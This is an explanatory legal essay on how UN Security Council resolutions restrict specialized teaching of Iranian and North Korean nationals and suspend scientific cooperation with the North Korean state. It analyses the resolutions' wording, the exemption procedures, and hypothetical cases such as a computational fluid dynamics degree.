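# UN Sanctions on Specialized Training and Scientific Cooperation with Weapons Programs

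## What UN sanctions on knowledge are and how they bind states

The United Nations Security Council can order UN member states to apply sanctions, meaning restrictions short of armed force, against a country, a group or a person. Most sanctions restrict goods and money, but some restrict knowledge. Since 2006 the Council has adopted measures against Iran and North Korea that limit what foreigners may teach their nationals and what technical data, software and expert help the two countries may receive. It has also limited joint work with scientists sponsored by the North Korean state. The aim is to keep foreign expertise from helping either country build nuclear weapons or the missiles that could carry them. The measures on North Korea remain in force. Those on Iran largely lapsed after the 2015 nuclear agreement. They returned in 2025 through snapback, a procedure in resolution 2231 (2015)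 for restoring them, but Iran, Russia and China reject that return as invalid.

### Article 41 and the verbs of a resolution

The Council's power to do this comes from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Once the Council determines under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists, it may choose measures under Article 41 that involve no armed force and call upon members to apply them. Article 41 says these "may include" breaking off all or some economic relations, cutting rail, sea, air, postal and radio links, and severing diplomatic relations. It does not mention teaching or research, but the omission has little legal weight because the list only gives examples. The book chapter *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* treats the list as open-ended, and the Council has adopted measures that resemble the examples much less than a restriction on university courses does.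 The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* counts among the Council's Article 41 measures the criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and a fund to pay for the damage of an invasion.

Articles 25 and 48 of the UN Charter oblige members to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Under Article 103, this duty prevails over their obligations under other treaties, so a government could not cite an existing science agreement with Pyongyang to justify continuing to train North Korean rocket engineers.

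Only decisions are binding, though, and the Council usually mixes them with requests in the same resolution. *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council's work, explains that not everything in a "Chapter VII resolution" is binding, contrary to common belief. The reader has to check each paragraph, and the best first clue is its opening verb. "Decides" signals an obligation, while "urges" and "invites" signal encouragement.

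"Calls upon" normally introduces an exhortation, which a state may ignore without breaking the law, but there are exceptions. In 1966 the Council used the phrase to authorize force. In its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice found two "calls upon" paragraphs binding (Verfassungsblog, 2024). One required South Africa to withdraw its administration from the territory, and the other required all states to refrain from dealings inconsistent with the illegality of its presence there. The Court looked at the terms of the resolution, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council had invoked, and any other circumstance that helped to settle the legal consequences.

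By that method, paragraph 17 of resolution 1737, the first UN text on teaching Iranians, fairly clearly urges states to act rather than requiring them to. In paragraph 6 of the resolution, reproduced in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006), the Council "decides" that states shall prevent technical assistance and training related to prohibited items. In paragraph 17 it only "calls upon" them to be vigilant and prevent specialized teaching in sensitive disciplines. The change of verb was presumably deliberate. Kerr's *UN Security Council Sanctions Iran* supports this reading, reporting that a draft circulated in October 2006 would have prohibited such teaching outright, and that the prohibition was dropped from the December text after months of bargaining, mainly to meet Russian and Chinese concerns. The Council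 also left paragraph 17 off the list of measures whose alleged violations its new committee was to examine.

Paragraph 17 is advisory, but in paragraph 19 the Council decided that all states must report within 60 days on their steps to implement a series of paragraphs that includes it. A government therefore had to report on what it had done about teaching, even though it had no firm duty to do anything. The Council seems to have wanted to keep some pressure on states to follow paragraph 17, but the reporting requirement is not enough to make that paragraph binding.

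The Council first used the same weak verb for North Korea, in paragraph 28 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1874 (2009)*. Seven years later it switched to "decides" in paragraph 17 of resolution 2270, which the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2016) reproduces in full. From March 2016, a state that let North Koreans study the forbidden subjects was breaching the Charter, not just disregarding advice.

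### Committees, experts and national law

Each sanctions regime has a committee made up of all fifteen Council members. The one for North Korea is called the 1718 Committee, after resolution 1718 (2006), which created it. Such a committee gathers information from governments about what they have done to implement the sanctions, examines alleged violations, rules on requests for exemptions and adds names or items to the sanctions lists. It also answers questions about what the sanctions allow. In 2016, several UN agencies asked the 1718 Committee to confirm that their dealings with North Korea, including proposed technical assistance, were permitted. The committee replied positively and reminded them of the resolutions.

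In resolution 1874 the Council asked the Secretary-General to appoint a Panel of Experts, with up to seven members and later eight, to investigate under the committee's direction. The Panel collected and analyzed information on how states applied the measures, especially cases of non-compliance, and recommended improvements. It could not punish anyone or compel an answer, and much of its work was correspondence. According to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (2016), the Panel sent 1,068 letters that year and visited 16 countries. Its mandate ended in 2024, and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of states working outside the UN, has since taken up the reporting.

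The same report suggests, at an early stage, that this system was poorly suited to policing the transfer of knowledge. The committee received 73 national reports on the implementation of resolution 2270, from a UN membership of 193. Of the 18 reports it received of alleged violations, fifteen concerned nuclear tests and missile launches, which seismographs and radar pick up, and three concerned intercepted shipments. No government reported a course, a doctorate or a joint experiment. The binding teaching ban was only ten months old by then, so the lack of reports may mean little, but teaching is also harder to detect because it leaves no wreckage or shipping records.

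The Security Council's decisions bind member states and the UN itself, but they bind universities and companies only through national law. In most countries, a vice-chancellor who admits a North Korean student to an aerospace course breaks no rule until the government has made one, given an authority the power to apply it, and set a penalty for breaking it. Straight after the vote on resolution 1737, the British ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, told the Council that states had to adopt the necessary legislation and that without it no one could expect the Council to meet its objective.

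Implementing the sanctions involves more than copying out the text. The Council referred to disciplines that "could contribute" to a weapons program, and someone has to turn that phrase into a list of degree courses, a visa question or a license requirement. Governments also have to reach the right people. The Philippine Bureau of Customs' *United Nations Security Council Res. No. 2270 (2016)* (2016), a circular of June 2016, forwarded the resolution to port collectors and other officials three months after its adoption and identified the provisions relevant to customs work. This is a sensible way to stop shipments of machine parts, but port officials have no role in doctoral supervision.

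Some states have laws that do cover it. The United States treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export", which may need a license. The United Kingdom requires many foreign students in sensitive subjects to obtain a government certificate before they enroll. Other states have nothing comparable, according to 38 North's *Intangible Transfer of Technology (ITT)*, an analysis on a website devoted to North Korea, and even states that accept the duty have wide discretion over which transactions and people it covers. A binding paragraph that restricts access to laboratories in one country can therefore have no effect in another.

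### Knowledge that moves without a shipment

Intangible technology transfer means passing on controlled know-how, data or software without shipping an object. An engineer can do this by e-mailing a design file, and a professor by training a visitor on a restricted instrument. 38 North lists e-mail, conversation, training and visual inspection among the channels, so even showing someone around can count.

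Two kinds of knowledge spread this way. The first is written technical data, such as drawings, test results, process settings and source code. People can copy data perfectly and send them anywhere in seconds, but officials can fairly easily specify in a regulation which kinds of drawing or program need a license. The second is tacit knowledge, the skill that a person gains through practice and cannot fully write down. A drawing may give every dimension of a centrifuge rotor, the fast-spinning tube that separates uranium isotopes, but people learn to balance the tube and recognize from its behavior that something is about to fail by practicing, usually beside someone who already knows how.

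A ban on exporting technical documents would not cover tacit knowledge, which people pass on through apprenticeship. In modern science, that mostly means graduate study, laboratory visits and joint projects. South Korean law covers both documents and tacit knowledge. The enforcement decree of its Foreign Trade Act lists transfer by telephone, fax and e-mail, by storage media such as paper and discs, and, as a separate category, through acts such as direction, education, training and presentation.

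A young weapons program may want equipment more than know-how. It buys finished components abroad, in shipments that can be intercepted, and must keep buying because components wear out or get used up. As the program matures, it tries to make the parts itself but lacks information about how to produce, operate and maintain them. According to 38 North, once domestic engineers have this information, the country depends less on foreign suppliers, and controls on goods become much less effective.

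In December 2006, Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, dismissed the new sanctions, claiming that his country's nuclear and missile programs relied on domestic expertise. Kerr reported this claim but noted that both programs were widely believed to still need some outside help. Self-sufficiency is a matter of degree, since a country that can machine a part may still have to import the right steel.

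The argument implies that the more a weapons program's scientists already know, the less a ban on teaching can withhold from them. North Korea had carried out four nuclear tests by the time the Security Council made the teaching ban on it binding.

Controls on training have to work before the teaching starts, because nobody can undo a transfer of knowledge. States can still control goods after they ship. In resolution 1874 the Council ordered states to seize and dispose of banned items they found when inspecting cargo. In resolution 1737 it required states exporting certain nuclear and missile-related goods that remained lawful to sell to Iran to obtain the right to verify where the goods were and how Iran was using them. States have no equivalent safeguard for a skill. A trained engineer can take it home, use it for a purpose the teacher never heard about, and teach it to others.

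The Iraqi biologist Rihab Taha earned a doctorate in England, where she concentrated on plant pathogens, and, according to 38 North, headed Iraq's biological weapons program in the 1980s. Her career shows that a person can take expertise from ordinary civilian research into weapons work without any suspicious shipment, though it doesn't establish how much the Iraqi program relied on what she had learned in England. The later UN teaching bans would not have covered her subject even if they had applied to Iraq, because they concern nuclear activities and delivery systems.

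### The restrictions in outline

The table lists the main restrictions on nuclear and missile knowledge and the verb the Council used for each. In November 2016 the Council used "clarifies" to specify what the existing teaching ban already covered, so the word creates no separate duty.

| Resolution | Year | Target | Verb | What is restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 | 2006 | North Korea | decides | Listed technology; technical training, advice, services and assistance for weapons-related items |
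| 1737 | 2006 | Iran | decides | Technology for enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water and delivery systems; related technical assistance and training; most nuclear cooperation through the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| 1737 | 2006 | Iran | calls upon | Specialized teaching or training |
| 1874 | 2009 | North Korea | calls upon | Specialized teaching or training |
| 2270 | March 2016 | North Korea | decides | Specialized teaching or training |
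| 2321 | November 2016 | North Korea | clarifies | Five further subjects under the teaching ban |
| 2321 | November 2016 | North Korea | decides | Scientific and technical cooperation with people or groups officially sponsored by or representing the state, with exemptions |

The UN Security Council imposed the suspension of scientific cooperation in paragraph 11 of *Resolution 2321 (2016)*. Writers often attribute it to resolution 2270, which the Council adopted nearly nine months earlier.

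## The ban on specialized teaching and training

Between 2006 and 2016 the Council wrote four versions of its rule on teaching, one for Iran and three for North Korea. Under every version, states should prevent "specialized teaching or training" of the target country's nationals, on their own territory or by their own nationals, in disciplines linked to sensitive nuclear work or to the means of delivering a nuclear weapon. Most of the differences in wording are small, but they determine which students a government has to turn away.

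### The 2006 bargaining over Iran

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave the Council's other permanent members a draft resolution on 24 October 2006. As Kerr quotes it, the draft prohibited teaching that "would contribute to Iran's nuclear and ballistic missile programs", which covered the whole nuclear program, including power stations. The Washington Examiner's *Iran, Students & Weapons Programs* (2006) quotes a New York Times report that the diplomats did not seem to have settled the ban's scope. The Times understood it to cover any education that could eventually help either program, which would include much undergraduate science.

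Kerr's *Iran Ignores Deadline; Security Council Split* says this draft prohibited states from teaching Iranians the relevant disciplines, but a report on DefenceTalk, a military news site, says it called on states to bar such teaching. A prohibition seems more likely, because Security Council Report's *Iran* (2006), an update written a week before the vote, notes that the negotiators had by then "softened" the prohibition, and a mere request would have left little to soften.

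Russia raised its objections on 3 November, when the five permanent members and Germany met at the British mission in New York. Scoop's *Cablegate* (2006) reproduces an American diplomatic cable about the meeting. Vitaly Churkin, the Russian ambassador, argued that the draft was too broad and would deny Iran what it needed for peaceful nuclear power. He wanted to restrict only help with the sensitive parts of the fuel cycle. The cycle covers making reactor fuel and handling it after use, and its sensitive parts can also yield material for a bomb. He also feared that harsh measures would lead Iran to shut out inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Wang Guangya, the Chinese ambassador, complained that the Europeans had borrowed too much from the recent resolution on North Korea, although Iran was not North Korea. John Bolton, for the United States, replied that the Russian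 amendments were at least 135 degrees away from what senior officials had agreed.

The cable contains nothing specific about teaching, but Security Council Report's *December 2006 Monthly Forecast* (2006) states that the Russian amendments, which China supported, rejected the training prohibitions along with the travel bans and asset freezes. The forecast adds that commercial interests may explain why Russia preferred to go slowly. Russia was building Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, and a ban on teaching anything useful to the nuclear program might have complicated training the plant's staff, depending on how far the draft's exemption for the plant extended.

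In Paris on 5 December, officials of the six governments agreed to avoid questioning Iran's right to peaceful nuclear activities and to restrict the sanctions to "proliferation sensitive" ones. The teaching clause therefore covered only disciplines that would contribute to "proliferation sensitive nuclear activities" and to delivery systems, and it also lost its binding verb. The Council listed the nuclear activities in paragraph 2 of the resolution: enrichment, reprocessing and work on heavy-water projects. A course on running an ordinary power reactor safely would have been a problem under the October draft, but probably not under the adopted text.

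Nobody mentioned teaching at the public meeting on 23 December, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *5612th meeting* (2006). Churkin said that the restrictions had to apply to the areas that worried the IAEA, that cooperation with Iran in other areas remained free, and that some of the wording could have been clearer. Wang called the measures limited and reversible. Tanzania's delegate did not want them to constrain legal and commercial dealings that had no bearing on proliferation. The American delegate, Alejandro Wolff, insisted that the resolution was "not open to interpretation", but he was talking about equipment, technology, technical assistance and money. The negotiators' reasons for softening the teaching clause therefore have to be inferred from their general complaints about breadth. The inference is fairly safe, since few measures in the October draft were broader.

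### Three versions for North Korea

The UN Security Council's June 2009 provision on teaching North Koreans copies its earlier provision on Iranians almost word for word, but replaces "would contribute" with "could contribute".

The Council had already used both "could" and "would" in resolution 1737. For most of the goods on the control lists, it banned items that "could" contribute to Iran's sensitive activities. For unlisted items, and for listed nuclear dual-use equipment with ordinary industrial uses, it banned a sale only if the exporting state determined that the item "would" contribute. Under "would", an official needs some reason to expect a contribution, not just a possibility of one, so this test protected trade that is mostly innocent. Applying it to teaching made sense, since most people who study physics never work with centrifuges.

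The 2009 version was broader than the one on Iran, but this time the Council asked governments to report only on arms, listed goods and finance, not on teaching.

The United Nations text of resolution 2270, which made the ban binding in March 2016, replaced an "and" with an "or", so the ban clearly covered disciplines that contributed to either nuclear activities or delivery systems. Read literally, the earlier versions covered only disciplines that contributed to both, which would have exempted a course on missile guidance. The Council is unlikely to have intended that. The "and" was probably loose drafting, since paragraph 10 of resolution 1737 uses "or" and then "and" for what seems to be the same group of people.

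For the first time, the Council also named subjects:

- advanced physics
- advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences
- geospatial navigation, meaning the methods of fixing a position on or above the earth
- nuclear engineering
- aerospace engineering
- aeronautical engineering
- "related disciplines"

The published summaries of that day's speeches contain no explanation of this choice. The United States and China had drafted the resolution, and Malaysia's ambassador said he would have preferred more time with the text, to avoid being presented with a fait accompli. Any discussion of the list probably took place between Washington and Beijing.

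North Korea tested another nuclear weapon in September 2016, and on 30 November the UN Security Council added five fields in paragraph 10 of resolution 2321: advanced materials science and advanced chemical, mechanical, electrical and industrial engineering. The list is not exhaustive ("includes, but is not limited to"), so a university cannot defend a course merely by showing that its subject is not listed. Because the paragraph only clarifies the existing ban, a state that let a North Korean study advanced materials science in the summer of 2016 was already in breach, even though the subject was not yet on any list.

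### The elements of the ban

The ban applies to North Korean citizens based on their nationality, whether they work for the army, a Chinese company or no one. A foreigner employed by a North Korean missile institute is not covered, though the suspension of cooperation may apply to him because it depends on official sponsorship or representation rather than nationality.

The Council made no provision for dual nationals. The ban is more naturally read as covering them, since a person with two nationalities is still a North Korean national and the Council set no test of which nationality counts for more. A government could nevertheless argue that it may treat its own citizen only as its own citizen. South Korean law regards people from the North as citizens of the South, so the question arises there for every defector who wants to study engineering.

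Refugees elsewhere are a harder case because fleeing a country does not in itself end a person's nationality, and paragraph 17 of resolution 2270 contains no exception for people who have fled. By contrast, the Council made exceptions for medical, safety and other humanitarian reasons in paragraphs 13 and 14, on expelling people who help to evade sanctions. A government that wanted to admit a refugee to specialized training might cite paragraph 48, in which the Council said it did not intend to harm North Korea's civilian population, but that is weak support. It could argue more persuasively from the aim of the ban, since someone who cannot safely go home is unlikely to work in a weapons laboratory there.

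A state must prevent the banned teaching on its territory, whoever the teacher is, and by its nationals anywhere. If a Canadian gives North Korean engineers such training in Pyongyang, Canada must prevent it. If she does so in Beijing, both Canada and China must. Paragraph 20, on shipping, covers a state's nationals, persons subject to its jurisdiction and entities incorporated in its territory. Of these, paragraph 17, on teaching, mentions only nationals. On a strict reading, a university's home state therefore has no duty over a campus that the university runs abroad with foreign lecturers, although the host state and the lecturers' own governments do have one.

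The ban is hard to apply to online teaching. Suppose a student in Pyongyang follows a live seminar taught from Lisbon. The words "within their territories" could describe either the teaching, which is given in Portugal, or the student, who is not there. This ambiguity does not matter if the lecturer is Portuguese, because Portugal must prevent its nationals from giving such teaching anywhere. If she is Brazilian, Brazil has the duty and Portugal can argue that it has none.

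It is also unclear whether someone who posts a recorded lecture online for the whole world is teaching North Koreans. The Council did not require that a teacher know the students are there, although "teaching" seems more naturally to mean instructing students one knows are present.

Read literally, "all Member States" includes North Korea, so the ban would require it to stop educating its own physicists. The Council presumably didn't intend this. In paragraph 32, on frozen assets, it explicitly wrote "all States except the DPRK" (Democratic People's Republic of Korea, the country's official name).

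The **level** of teaching or training covered is the vaguest element of the ban. The Council never defined "specialized", the word that limits the whole ban, and it did not mention degrees, so there is no general exemption for undergraduates. A bachelor's course in nuclear engineering is almost certainly specialized, while first-year calculus is not, even though missile designers need it.

The word "advanced" also helps somewhat in determining which courses the ban covers. It qualifies physics, computer simulation and all five fields added in November 2016, but not geospatial navigation or nuclear, aerospace and aeronautical engineering. The Council seems to have regarded the unqualified fields as sensitive even at the introductory level, while leaving room for ordinary degrees in physics or mechanical engineering. The material in such degrees usually becomes advanced in the third or fourth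 year, and each state has to decide at what point it does.

"Training" does not require a degree or enrollment, so a three-day workshop on simulation software could qualify. It is less clear that a twenty-minute conference talk would, because reporting results to an audience is not obviously training them, even if they learn from it. "Related computer sciences" is also vague. Because the phrase follows "advanced computer simulation", it most naturally means the fields that simulation depends on, such as numerical methods and parallel computing, rather than all of computer science.

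In all four texts, the ban depends on whether the subject taught would, or could, contribute to a weapons program, not on whether a particular student would help one or intends to. Most branches of engineering meet the "could" test. For the subjects it named, the Council largely settled the question in resolution 2321, which describes specialized teaching that could contribute to the North Korean programs as including the five added fields. That leaves a state little room to argue that its own course in advanced chemical engineering is harmless.

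The "would" test is hard to apply to a discipline, because a discipline contributes nothing until someone uses it in a laboratory. A government that takes the Iranian wording seriously therefore has to consider where the applicant studied before, who is paying, and what he is likely to do afterwards. Governments attempt this through visa screening. The text on North Koreans doesn't require this inquiry, and it applies even to applicants with a clean record.

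The bans for Iran and North Korea also differ in the nuclear and missile work they cover. The Council defined "proliferation sensitive nuclear activities" for Iran but left the phrase undefined in resolutions 1874 and 2270 on North Korea. Since it had ordered North Korea to give up all its existing nuclear programs, a state could reasonably treat any nuclear work there as sensitive, including work on a power reactor. The preamble to resolution 2270 states that all North Korean ballistic missile launches contribute to the development of delivery systems, and paragraph 5 rules out technical cooperation on launches that use ballistic missile technology, even if they are described as part of a satellite program. A stated civilian purpose therefore does not exempt a course for satellite-launch engineers from the ban.

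Resolution 2270 requires states to prevent the covered teaching and training, which means seeing that it doesn't happen. Elsewhere the resolution orders states to "prohibit" things, such as leasing ships to North Korea, and a state can largely meet an order of that kind by passing a law and enforcing it. The duty to prevent more plausibly requires a serious effort, with rules that apply to universities and someone to check compliance, than guaranteed success. An absolute duty would put a state in breach whenever a covered course took place, even one it had no means of discovering. The Council did not specify what effort is enough.

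The Security Council left several provisions out of the teaching ban that it included elsewhere in the same resolution. Under paragraph 27, the catch-all clause on goods, an item is banned "if the State determines" that it could contribute. Paragraph 17 has no such phrase, so a government's sincere belief that a course is safe does not settle whether the course is allowed. The 1718 Committee can approve exceptions for aviation fuel in advance, but it has no stated power to do so for teaching. Banks had ninety days to close their joint ventures with North Korean banks, but the Council gave students no time to finish their degrees. On paper, the teaching ban is therefore one of the more rigid measures in the resolution, and its only flexibility lies in its undefined terms.

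### A master's degree in computational fluid dynamics

Suppose a North Korean citizen applies today to a university in Brazil for a master's degree in computational fluid dynamics, the use of computers to calculate how gases and liquids move. Engineers use the same equations and much of the same software for wind turbines, car bodies and the cooling of buildings as they do for rocket nozzles and warheads re-entering the atmosphere.

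She is a North Korean national, and it doesn't matter who employs her. The teaching would take place in Brazil, so Brazil has the duty even if every lecturer is foreign. A master's degree devoted to one technique is specialized in the ordinary sense of the word. The subject is a form of advanced computer simulation, which the Council named in March 2016, and it overlaps with aerospace engineering. Even if the Council had named no subjects, the ban would cover this one because it could clearly contribute to a missile. Brazil therefore has to prevent the course, and it cannot ask the committee for an exemption under paragraph 17. The table lists variations on this case, each with one fact changed.

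| Changed fact | Result for the course | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She applies in 2012 | Lawful under the teaching clause, though contrary to the Council's request | Resolution 1874 only called upon states to prevent it |
| She began in 2015 and is halfway through in March 2016 | Brazil has to stop it | The Council gave no time to finish |
| Her thesis is on blood flow in arteries | Still banned | The test concerns the discipline, not the project |
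| She applies for a bachelor's degree in civil engineering with one introductory class on fluids | Probably allowed | The class is neither specialized nor advanced |
| She also holds a Chinese passport | Probably banned | She remains a North Korean national |
| She is a refugee with permanent residence in Brazil | Unclear | The wording includes her, but the aim of the ban hardly does |
| She is a Russian citizen whom a North Korean institute employs | Outside the teaching ban | Nationality decides; the cooperation suspension may apply |
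| A Brazilian professor teaches the course in Pyongyang | Banned | Brazil must prevent such teaching by its nationals anywhere |
| She watches the lectures as free recordings from Pyongyang | Unclear | The lecturer may not be teaching her in the sense of the clause |

If the applicant were Iranian, Brazil could admit him without breaching paragraph 17 of resolution 1737, whose present status is in dispute, because the paragraph only calls upon states to act. To follow the Council's advice, the government would have to ask whether the degree would contribute to enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water work or delivery systems. It probably would not if he has spent five years designing ventilation for hospitals and has a job waiting at the same firm. An applicant from a company that makes missile airframes who proposes to study flow at several times the speed of sound would probably fail that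 test. Brazil would still have to refuse a North Korean with the hospital engineer's career.

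## The suspension of scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea

The teaching ban covers teachers and pupils, but much scientific contact is between colleagues, who can learn a great deal by sharing instrument readings or writing a paper together. Paragraph 11 of UN Security Council resolution 2321 covers this contact separately, requiring every state to suspend its scientific and technical cooperation with "persons or groups officially sponsored by or representing" North Korea.

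The measure attracted little notice. The Council took nearly three months to agree on the resolution, longer than after any earlier North Korean test, and adopted it unanimously. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *7821st meeting* (2016), the American ambassador, Samantha Power, said the resolution was new in three ways, in that it cut North Korea's export earnings, restricted its diplomats and tightened cargo inspections, but she did not mention science. The 1718 Committee's annual report for 2018, which the UN Security Council published, includes the teaching ban in its summary of the sanctions but not the suspension, which appears only in a later list of exemptions.

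### A general halt and its exemptions

Under the teaching ban, a state has to act only if a subject is linked to weapons. Paragraph 11 works the other way round. All cooperation with officially sponsored North Koreans stops, on bird migration as much as on rocket fuel, and an activity can go ahead only if it fits an exemption. An official with a project on her desk would work through five questions:

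1. Is the activity scientific or technical cooperation? If not, paragraph 11 does not apply.
2. Does it involve people or groups whom the North Korean state officially sponsors, or who represent it? If not, paragraph 11 does not apply, though the teaching ban may.
3. Is it a medical exchange? If so, it may go ahead, and the state need not tell the committee.
4. Does it belong to one of three sensitive fields: nuclear science and technology, aerospace and aeronautics, or advanced methods of manufacturing? If so, it must wait until the committee finds that this particular activity will not contribute to North Korea's sensitive nuclear activities or its ballistic missile-related programs.
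5. Does it concern any other field? Then the state makes that finding itself and notifies the committee in advance. If it omits either step, the activity may not go ahead.

The test in the last two steps, "will not contribute", is demanding because it requires a negative finding, and work may not start until someone makes that finding. The finding must concern a "particular activity", so it cannot clear a ten-year partnership between two universities that have not yet chosen their projects.

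In the three sensitive fields, the committee's fifteen members must approve cooperation by consensus, so any one of them can block a request permanently. Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee* (2018) describes a written procedure that allows a decision to pass within five working days if no member objects. A member can also place a hold on the decision, normally for up to six months, and request up to three more months in extraordinary circumstances. A research group might get its answer in a week or wait nine months.

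In every other field, the state notifies the committee instead of asking for its approval. The Council did not expressly give the committee power to overrule the state's finding, although a member that doubts the finding can raise the matter. Much therefore depends on the state's initial classification of the project, because the committee receives only a notification if the state places the project outside the sensitive fields.

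An exemption from paragraph 11 does not lift any other sanction. The teaching ban has no exemption procedure, so even a joint project the committee has approved may not include specialized training for North Koreans in subjects such as advanced materials science.

Paragraph 5 of resolution 2270 also still bans technical cooperation on launches. The committee can approve cooperation in aerospace engineering, but its 2018 list of exemptions contains none for paragraph 5, so it probably could not approve cooperation on a weather-satellite launch. It would also have to find that the cooperation would not help North Korea develop delivery systems, and the Council repeated in resolution 2321 that all the country's ballistic missile launches do. The committee might approve aerospace work unconnected with launches, such as a study of how birds damage airliner engines.

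### A volcano, a machine tool and a hospital

Mount Paektu is a volcano on North Korea's border with China. NPR reported in December 2018 that North Korean and Western geologists were studying it together. The North Korean members of such a team are officially sponsored under almost any interpretation of the term, the work is not a medical exchange, and geology is not one of the sensitive fields. The foreign scientists' own governments therefore decide whether the work can proceed. For a team from London, Britain must determine that the study will not help the banned programs and tell the committee before the work begins.

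That finding should be fairly easy to make, but it isn't automatic. Seismometers record explosions as well as movements of magma, so a cautious official might ask whether North Korea could learn something about how other countries detect its nuclear tests. James Hammond, a geophysicist at Birkbeck, University of London, who works on the study, told NPR that getting approval to bring in sensitive seismic equipment took nearly two years of work with the British and American governments. That approval is separate from a finding under paragraph 11, and a project may need both, so the delay is not evidence of how paragraph 11 works.

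Suppose that a foreign engineering faculty wants to work with Kim Chaek University of Technology in Pyongyang on software that corrects for heat distortion in a computer-controlled milling machine. This is an advanced production technique, so the partners need the committee's approval, and they are unlikely to get it. Accurate milling is useful for pump housings, but also for centrifuge and missile parts, and the partners would have to convince fifteen governments that their improvement will help neither the nuclear nor the missile program. Even with approval, they would need a separate exemption to ship the machine, because in resolution 2397 (2017) the Council banned the supply of all industrial machinery to North Korea. If the project were instead about a safety guard for a forty-year-old lathe, the technique would hardly be advanced, and the faculty's own state could decide whether to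 allow the work.

Research is harder to classify when its civilian purpose sounds convincing. NPR described a 2016 paper in which a researcher at Kim Chaek and colleagues at Jilin University in China modeled trucks with several steerable axles and presented the method as a way to prevent jackknifing. Commercial trucking companies have little use for such axles, which are heavy and expensive, but the 16-wheel trucks that carry North Korea's largest missiles have them. The work probably predates paragraph 11, but a government that received the same proposal today could easily classify it as road safety research, outside the sensitive fields, and approve it without consulting anyone who knew about missile trucks.

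The hospital case seems the simplest. If three surgeons from Pyongyang spend a month at a hospital in Stockholm and Swedish colleagues return the visit, the exchange is medical and needs no finding or notification. The Council also did not make the medical exception depend on what the visitors might do with their new skills.

Other sanctions can still apply. If the visitors take paid posts, resolution 2375 (2017) requires Sweden to get the committee's approval for their work permits. Equipment for the hospital in Pyongyang may need a humanitarian exemption under resolution 2397. UNICEF had to request one in March 2024 to bring in items for its cold chain, which keeps vaccines refrigerated, according to a committee letter published by the UN Security Council (2024).

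The medical exception probably does not extend far into engineering. Kee Park, a Harvard neurosurgeon who has often visited North Korea, told NPR that its researchers had built a CT scanner from scratch and that the country was making its own artificial knees. Training surgeons to implant those knees is a medical exchange, but helping a factory machine them to a hundredth of a millimeter looks more like advanced manufacturing, which would need the committee's approval.

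### Undefined terms

The Council did not define "officially sponsored". The phrase more naturally means people whom the state has chosen, sent or funded for the activity in question than everyone who draws a state salary. The broader reading would cover practically every scientist in North Korea, because the universities and research institutes belong to the state, and the Council could then have written "nationals", as it did for teaching. The narrower reading rarely changes the result, because a scientist in Pyongyang is unlikely to join a foreign project without official permission. One researcher told NPR that the North Koreans in his laboratory had come under an agreement with his university, and visitors who arrive that way are probably sponsored on either reading.

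The choice of reading matters more for North Koreans who have left the country. The North Korean government does not sponsor a refugee who works as a chemist in Seoul, so her colleagues are allowed to do research with her, even though the teaching ban, read literally, applies to her.

It is also unclear whose cooperation a state must suspend. In paragraphs 22 and 32 of the same resolution, on ship insurance and trade finance, the Council expressly included people and entities under a state's jurisdiction. Paragraph 11 has no such wording and refers to "the State engaging in" cooperation. A government could argue that it only has to halt its own programs, not those of private universities. The text gives this argument some support, but the wider reading fits the purpose better, because the narrow one would exempt a large part of ordinary research and the Council put no limit on who the foreign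 partner might be.

"Cooperation" is also undefined. Joint research that leads to a shared paper counts under any reading, whether the subject is volcanoes or machine learning. Official visits in non-medical fields are less clear-cut but probably count too, because the Council would not have needed an exception for medical exchanges unless exchanges otherwise counted as cooperation.

Sharing data privately with a North Korean institute for a common purpose would count as cooperation. Posting the same data on a public website probably would not, because the scientists never deal with each other. Reviewing a North Korean manuscript for a journal also seems to fall outside the suspension, even if the referee's comments improve the paper, because the referee is advising the editor rather than working with the author. Organizing a workshop with a North Korean institute is cooperation in the ordinary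 sense of the word, but listening to a North Korean speaker at a large conference is not.

The suspension applied equally to projects already under way in November 2016. "Suspend" most naturally refers to something in progress, and the Council allowed no time for winding down, although in paragraph 31 it gave states 90 days to close offices and bank accounts in North Korea. A geology project with two years left, for example, had to stop at once but could resume after the foreign government had made its finding and notified the committee. A paper that the partners had already written is a harder case, because publishing it involves little new cooperation but answering the referees' questions together involves some.

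The exemptions also leave a gap because their test covers only nuclear and missile programs. Yongzhou Hu of Zhejiang University told NPR about his work with a North Korean researcher to make drugs distantly related to nerve agents. Even if such research could help a chemical weapons program, a state could find in good faith that it would not contribute to nuclear weapons or missiles, and let it continue under paragraph 11. Any restriction would have to come from the separate controls on chemical weapons technology.

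### The public record of requests and notifications

The committee's annual reports for 2016, 2018 and 2021 itemize approvals but give no figure for notifications under paragraph 11, so they do not show how often states have cleared cooperation themselves. The table draws on the reports that the UN Security Council published for 2016 and 2018 and on the one attached to its *Letter dated 16 December 2021 from the Chair* (2021).

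| Year | Approvals and notifications under other provisions | Under paragraph 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 approvals concerning bank accounts | None reported |
| 2018 | 15 humanitarian approvals, 1 for a bank account, 1 for a joint venture | None reported |
| 2021 | 9 new humanitarian approvals, 2 other approvals, 12 notifications of oil transfers | 1 approval, for medical training |

The entry for 2016 means little because the report went to the Council only three weeks after the Council adopted the paragraph. The later entries are more informative but still hard to interpret. The committee counted notifications of oil transfers in 2021, so it does publish such figures for some measures. Perhaps no state sent a notification about science, or the committee did not think the number worth printing. The reports also list approvals but not refusals, so a project that a member blocked would not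 appear in them.

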